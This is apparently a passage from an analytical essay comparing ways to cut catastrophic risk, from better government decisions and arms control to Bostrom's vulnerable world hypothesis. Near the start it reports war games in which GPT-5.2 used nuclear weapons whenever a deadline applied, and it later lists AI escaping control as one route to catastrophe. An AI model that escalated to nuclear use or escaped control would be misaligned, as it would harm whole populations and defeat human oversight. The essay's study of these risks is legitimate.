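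In a slower crisis, the time available depends on what the rival does. Suppose a leader expects a rival to act in 12 hours and her staff need six hours to prepare options, which leaves her six to think. If AI cuts the preparation to one hour, she has 11. But if the rival also uses AI and can now act in four hours, she has only three. She might still have to buy the system, because without it the rival would act before her staff had finished.

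When AI helps a health ministry decide faster in an outbreak, the hours saved are a real gain because the virus doesn't speed up in response, but speed is more dangerous among rivals. Anadolu's *81 years after first atomic test, AI increases nuclear risks* describes a 2025 study in which SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, warned that AI could shorten decision-making in a crisis and encourage officials to act before anyone had verified the information.

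According to Jacobs, Zhao expects military planners to rely more on AI when they have very little time. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint when there was no deadline but used nuclear weapons every time there was one. An armed force that has tested its system only in exercises without time pressure may therefore know little about how it will behave when leaders depend on it most.

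## Better decisions compared with other ways to reduce the risk

Even if a better advisory council, an hour of training or a well-tested AI adviser helps a government decide well, the same money and talent might save more lives if they went to a treaty, a vaccine or safer AI systems. A simple model shows what the comparison depends on.

Let r be the yearly chance of a dangerous crisis, counting serious false alarms as crises. Let e be the chance that a decision error turns such a crisis into a catastrophe. Let k be the yearly chance of a catastrophe by any other route, such as a terrorist's pathogen, an AI system that escapes control, or a war that well-informed leaders choose because of a commitment problem. If a catastrophe would do L units of harm, the expected loss each year is

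(r × e + k) × L.

For illustration, take r = 5%, e = 2% and k = 0.1%. Decision errors then have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year (0.05 × 0.02), the same as all other routes combined, so the total annual risk is 0.2%. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. Halving e lowers this to about 14%. If leaders never made such errors, the risk would still be about 10%.

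Halving r or k would help just as much as halving e, but only because of the numbers chosen. If e were 0.2% and k were 0.19%, the total would be the same, but halving e would lower the century's risk only from 18.1% to 17.7%. How much better decisions would reduce the risk therefore depends heavily on what share of it comes from decision errors, which nobody knows.

L multiplies everything in the brackets, so if the worst case becomes ten times as bad, halving either e or k becomes ten times as valuable. Shulman and Thornley argue in a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk, even if they give no special weight to the far future. To choose between responses, a government also needs to know what each one costs, how far money can change r, e, k or L, and how many people are already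 working on it.

A larger L can change the ranking if it also changes the other terms. Suppose weapons become ten times as destructive, and this frightens leaders into avoiding crises, so that r falls from 5% to 1%. Halving e is then worth twice as much as before, while halving k is worth ten times as much. Better decisions have become more valuable in absolute terms but less valuable relative to the alternatives. If fear of a decisive new weapon instead caused more crises, better decisions would become more valuable relative to the alternatives.

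The model also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports an "extraordinary level of uncertainty" in estimates of escalation, mainly because people disagree about how escalation works, including whether anyone could control a war after the first use of a nuclear weapon. If r is between 2% and 10% and e is between 0.2% and 10%, the yearly risk from decision errors is between 0.004% and 1%.

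The terms will also change over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that a rapid burst of new technology will raise the yearly risk of catastrophe significantly for many years. If the total yearly risk were 0.6% for the next 20 years and 0.2% after that, the century's risk would be about 24%, with nearly half of it in the first 20 years. A reform that took 20 years to improve decisions would not reduce the risk in that first period.

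### Where the rivals fit in the model

| Response | What it could lower | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control | r through fewer crises, L through smaller arsenals | One side cheats, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons |
| Limits on technology | k | Responsible developers obey and others don't |
| Defence | k and L | A rival attacks before the defence is ready |
| Resilience | L | Leaders take more risks because they expect to survive |
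| Technical safety | k through fewer accidents, r through fewer false alarms | People rely on the safer system in more dangerous roles |
| Better decisions | e | An aggressive state becomes more effective |

Resilience means preparing to survive a catastrophe and recover from it. If stored food and emergency crops halved the famine deaths in the largest simulated nuclear war, L would fall by 47%. Halving e in the model lowers the expected loss by only 25%, because errors cause half of the risk. Stored food would also help regardless of what started the war. But if the soot doesn't rise as high as the modellers assume, there would be much less famine to prevent.

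Defences are harder to assess. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that they can be good enough in every field where AI creates a danger, though they may remove some risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that a leading military power might strike first if it expected its rivals to develop defences that would end its advantage.

In biology, defenders may face too many possible attacks. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) imagines a million attacks that each take a year to develop a defence against, so working through them all takes a million years. This is too gloomy if one defence works against many attacks, as a good mask does against airborne germs. But the paper also points out that having a defence isn't enough, because someone has to decide correctly, and in time, to use it.

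Better decisions can make a defence more valuable. Suppose a vaccine stockpile would save 80% of the people at risk if ministers released it at once, and nobody if they hesitated. If they release it at once half the time, it saves 40% on average. If planning and practice raise that to three quarters of the time, it saves 60% on average with no extra doses. However, faster decisions would save nobody if there were no stockpile to release.

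Arms control and better decisions, by contrast, are partial substitutes. If a treaty halves the number of crises, halving e prevents only half as many catastrophes as it would have without the treaty. The best use of the next dollar therefore depends on what a country has already done. A country that has stockpiled vaccine but has no plan for using it should probably work on its decisions first, while one with a good plan but no stockpile should buy the vaccine.

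### What $500 million might buy

Most of the figures that allow a comparison are about nuclear war. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, defined as nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people. Participants typically spent nine hours on the questions. The median expert gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe before 2045, or about 0.25% a year. The median superforecaster gave 1%, or about 0.05% a year.

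Participants also judged six policies. The two they liked most were fail-safe reviews and a secure communications network that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk in a crisis. The table gives the median answers.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| How much the network would lower that risk | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that states set up the network | 15% | 10% |
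| The same chance if someone spends $500 million on it | 25% | 18% |
| How much fail-safe reviews would lower the risk | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that states adopt the reviews | 15% | 7% |
| The same chance if someone spends $500 million on it | 30% | 10% |

Multiplying these answers gives a rough cost per life saved. According to the experts, $500 million would raise the chance of getting the network by 10 percentage points, and the network would cut a 5% risk of catastrophe by a quarter. The money would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.125 percentage points (0.1 × 0.25 × 5%). With 10 million deaths, the minimum to count as a catastrophe, this saves 12,500 lives on average, at $40,000 each. Their answers imply a cost of about $33,000 per life for fail-safe reviews. The superforecasters' answers imply about $420,000 per life for the network and $1.7 million for the reviews.

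American agencies usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so even the highest of these prices would be good value for the government. But multiplying median answers gives only a rough estimate, and the answers are judgements about events that nobody has seen. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia or the Middle East.

We can use these figures to estimate how much work on decisions would have to achieve to compete. On the experts' numbers, spending $500 million on fail-safe reviews lowers the total risk by 3%. If decision errors cause half of the risk, a programme with the same budget would have to prevent 6% of the catastrophic errors. On the superforecasters' numbers, the network is a better use of the money than the reviews and lowers the risk by 1.2%, so the programme would have to prevent about 2.4% of the errors.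 Neither target sounds impossible, but nobody seems to have estimated how many catastrophic errors a training course or a reformed council would prevent. We also don't know whether Friedman's two-minute lesson changed any decisions.

The comparison is also less clear-cut than the table of alternatives suggests, because the communications network is itself a way to improve decisions. It would let a leader ask what a rival intends, as China asked the Americans in Warsaw in 1962. The network needs every nuclear-armed state to take part, whereas one government can reform its own council without anyone else's agreement. That is an advantage of council reform only if the leader wants it, and many leaders have reasons to refuse.

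Preventing a particular crisis might do more than either policy. The median expert thought there was a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and that an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe, from 5% to 10%. This implies a risk of about 3.3% if China doesn't invade, so reliably preventing an invasion would lower the risk by a third. Nobody knows what that would cost. Summits between rivals would cost less, but the median participant didn't expect them to change the risk.

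Some philanthropic groups have tried to compare ways of reducing nuclear risk with other uses of money. CEARCH's *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)* estimates the value of limiting arsenals, assuming that survivors wouldn't have more children to replace the dead. That assumption matters when comparing the prevention of nuclear war with the prevention of malaria, but hardly matters when comparing arms control with better decisions, because arms control and better decisions would prevent the same deaths.

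Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, stresses deep uncertainty about how likely nuclear war is, what it would do and which measures reduce the risk. It also reports a large fall in philanthropic funding for nuclear security, which may have left good projects without money. To choose among them, Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom* looks for "impact multipliers", features that make one grant do more good than another. If working in a neglected field makes a dollar three times as useful, and focusing on the largest wars makes it four times as useful, a grant that does both is 12 times as useful, provided the two advantages are independent.

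Founders Pledge also thinks the worst possible biological catastrophes are disproportionately neglected. If so, a large L affects the ranking indirectly. When governments and donors prepare mainly for ordinary disasters, the cheapest remaining opportunities may be those aimed at the worst disasters.

### Why 80,000 Hours is less confident than before

Moss, Clayton and Green recall that in 2017 Whittlestone called improving institutional decisions "among the most pressing problems to work on". In its current profile, 80,000 Hours still rates the field as "Recommended" and says working on it may be among the best ways to improve the long-term future. But 80,000 Hours is less confident about it than about better-defined problems such as AI safety and nuclear risk.

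The main reason is that the people 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about what to do. Some favour forecasting or prediction markets, and others favour voting reform, better governance of AI companies or giving future generations a voice in government. These approaches have little in common, so evidence that one works is almost no reason to think the others do. Institutions may also ignore a method that works.

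It is also unclear how neglected the field is. 80,000 Hours guesses that 100 to 1,000 people work full-time on the parts it finds most exciting, while many more consultants and researchers work on decision-making in general. If a field's progress depends on the percentage growth in its workforce, one more person adds ten times as much to a field of 100 as to a field of 1,000.

If prediction markets are as useful as their supporters say, it is also strange that companies haven't adopted them widely, although American gambling law partly explains why. This objection is much weaker for methods that protect future generations, since no company can earn much from them.

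### Broad and targeted work

80,000 Hours' doubts are part of a wider debate about how to improve the future. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, distinguishes between broad and targeted attempts. A targeted attempt addresses one issue, such as a pathogen or a treaty, while a broad one improves people's ability to deal with many problems, including unforeseen ones. 80,000 Hours' *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017) describes the difference as one between changes that matter greatly in a few scenarios and changes that help in many. Improving state decisions is mostly broad work.

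Whether it is better to improve decisions generally or to work on a single danger depends partly on how evenly the risk is spread. Suppose four dangers each carry a yearly risk of 0.05%, and a fixed sum can lower either all four risks by 2% or one of them by 10%. The broad option removes 0.004 percentage points and the targeted one removes 0.005, which is only slightly more. But if one danger accounts for 0.17 of the 0.2 percentage points of total yearly risk, targeting it removes 0.017, over four times as much as the broad option. Someone who thinks that AI is by far the largest danger should therefore usually work on AI directly.

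According to EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, supporters of broad work often argue that it has a better track record than attempts to steer the distant future in a particular way. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made this argument decades before Beckstead, using Jeremy Bentham and Karl Marx as examples. Nobody in 1850 could have worked on nuclear safety, but people who spread education and science then probably helped later generations deal with problems they themselves had never imagined.

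This is good evidence for broad work when nobody can foresee the dangers. It is weaker now that we can name several of them and some may arrive within a decade. The successes were also things like schools and scientific research, which are very different from teaching cabinet ministers about probability.

Broad work can also fail at more points. For a forecasting course to prevent a war, an official who takes it has to learn something, use it in a real estimate, get the estimate to the leader and change the leader's mind. If each step succeeds half the time, all four succeed one time in 16. A course can make up for this if it helps thousands of officials with many kinds of decisions.

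The best argument for broad work on decisions is that governments also have to choose among the other ways to reduce the risk. Suppose a government spends $10 billion a year on reducing catastrophic risks. If better judgement makes this spending 5% more effective, it is worth as much as another $500 million a year. The gain could be much larger if the government is paying for something useless, or for something that makes a war more likely.

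But the argument applies only if poor judgement is what holds the government back. If officials lack basic facts about which dangers are largest, 80,000 Hours thinks research on priorities would help more. Officials may also know what to do but lack the votes or the money. And if a government wants a weapon, better judgement will help it choose a more effective one.

### Competence and aims

In an analysis of the field that 80,000 Hours recommends, Lizka Vaintrob distinguishes between making an institution more competent and giving it better aims. In her simplest model, the good an institution does is roughly its competence multiplied by the value of its aims. If its aims are harmful, making it more competent increases the harm it does.

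Suppose a free forecasting tool raises the competence of two governments from 10 to 12. One has mildly good aims, worth +0.5, and the other has bad aims, worth −1. The tool adds 1 unit of good through the first government and 2 units of harm through the second, so it leaves the world worse off.

Vaintrob therefore prefers to help institutions whose aims are already good, or to improve aims and competence together. She considers several objections, including that most institutions may have fairly benign aims, since few exist to hurt anyone, and that those with good aims may adopt better methods sooner. She remains sceptical, because a few very harmful institutions could outweigh many useful ones, and plenty of harmful institutions are quick to adopt new methods.

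Improving aims raises the problem of who decides what counts as an improvement. Most of the 43 people who commented on the definition by Moss and colleagues disliked its reference to the aims of effective altruism, and their most common worry was that it would put off outsiders. A foreign ministry might accept a course on calibration from effective altruists, but it would probably refuse one on what the country's aims should be.

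Vaintrob's objection is weaker when the aim is to prevent catastrophes, because even an aggressive ruler wants to avoid starting a nuclear war by mistake. But competence can affect the other terms too. A ruler who trusts his advisers to manage crises may start more of them, and in the model the benefit of halving e disappears if r doubles, or if greater competence raises k from 0.1% to 0.15%, for example by helping the state build a biological weapon that it would otherwise have failed to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's skill at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

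It makes sense to choose improvements that prevent mistakes without making aggression easier. A hotline, a fail-safe review or a "do not launch" option on the president's list does little to help a ruler who is planning an invasion. Better forecasts of how a neighbour's army will fight could help him a great deal, though they could also persuade him not to invade.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

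Bostrom is mainly concerned with dangers that better decisions by individual states might not reduce much. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

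Devastation here means that at least 15% of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half for more than a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

If physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, good judgement in a cabinet would do little to prevent attacks once the method was public. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and nothing could deter them, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) makes such an easily made bomb seem less far-fetched by calculating that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion costs only about $50,000 as electricity. Nuclear weapons are expensive because their materials are so hard to make, and nobody could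 have known that in advance.

In another of Bostrom's cases, a new technology lets the state that strikes first survive almost unharmed. Each state then has a strong incentive to attack, even if its leaders judge everything correctly. Bostrom calls more caution and risk assessment generally "a weak and limited strategy", because one state's caution doesn't restrain the others and an assessment helps only if it leads to some other measure.

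Caution can help more when the danger is a hidden flaw in a technology. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatonnes and got 15, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had calculated that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and luckily they were right. But Bostrom doubts that even a known 1% chance of destroying the world would have stopped the Manhattan Project, because its leaders feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

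His general remedies are much stronger global governance to control states and extremely effective preventive policing to control individuals. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of the world's output. The total would be roughly $1 trillion a year, or 2,000 times the sum in the nuclear survey.

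Bostrom gives two reasons for not waiting until a black ball appears. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous recipe could spread online within hours. States also negotiate slowly, and decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament. But he offers no overall judgement on whether anyone should build the system, and warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government might fall permanently under a bad ideology.

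Critics think he underrates other remedies. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that most dangerous technologies have technical countermeasures. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could stop an engineered pandemic without surveillance of laboratories, and faster progress would bring these defenses sooner. Limits on technology may also restrain the wrong people. For example, a ban on enriching uranium with lasers would stop companies that make reactor fuel but probably not North Korea.

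Readers commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replied that an antidote protects no one until people have it. An attacker may need to release a pathogen only once, while defenders have to protect everyone for as long as the danger lasts. This seems right, and it makes speeding up all technology at once a gamble. The argument is a weaker objection to speeding up vaccines and masks in particular, which Bostrom also supports.

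Another objection is that a powerful world state would itself be a catastrophic risk. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that states and empires have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A world state would have to suppress dissent to stay in power, and no rival could oppose it or offer refuge. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* rejects worldwide surveillance partly because it would make permanent totalitarian rule more likely. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Robin Hanson (2018) also warns against relying too much on governance and doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way.

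Surveillance might create some of the people it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of those who want to destroy civilisation. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese novel, which is weak evidence. He also objects that the urn makes inventions look random, and wants researchers to map which technologies are likely to lead to dangerous ones. Such a map would help governments choose what to limit, but it might also help attackers find dangerous technologies.

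Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would do much to reduce the risk from individuals. He estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might lower that risk by only 5% or 10%, because with some technologies, one such person would be enough. Changing the motives of a few powerful states could help much more. A weapon that favours whoever strikes first would be far less alarming if the countries that had it felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

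If Bostrom is right about where technology is heading, k will grow, and better decisions by separate states will address a shrinking share of the risk. But decisions about surveillance and world government would then be among the most important that states ever make, and a world state would have no rival to correct its mistakes. Suppose worldwide surveillance lowered k from 0.1% to 0.05% but added a 0.06% yearly chance of a permanent tyranny as bad as any other catastrophe. The surveillance would then leave the world worse off, and nobody can estimate either number precisely enough to rule this out.

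Narrower measures avoid that gamble. Bostrom himself suggests background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that AI monitors could watch for dangerous activity with less loss of privacy if their memories were regularly wiped, though people would still have to trust whoever ran the monitors.
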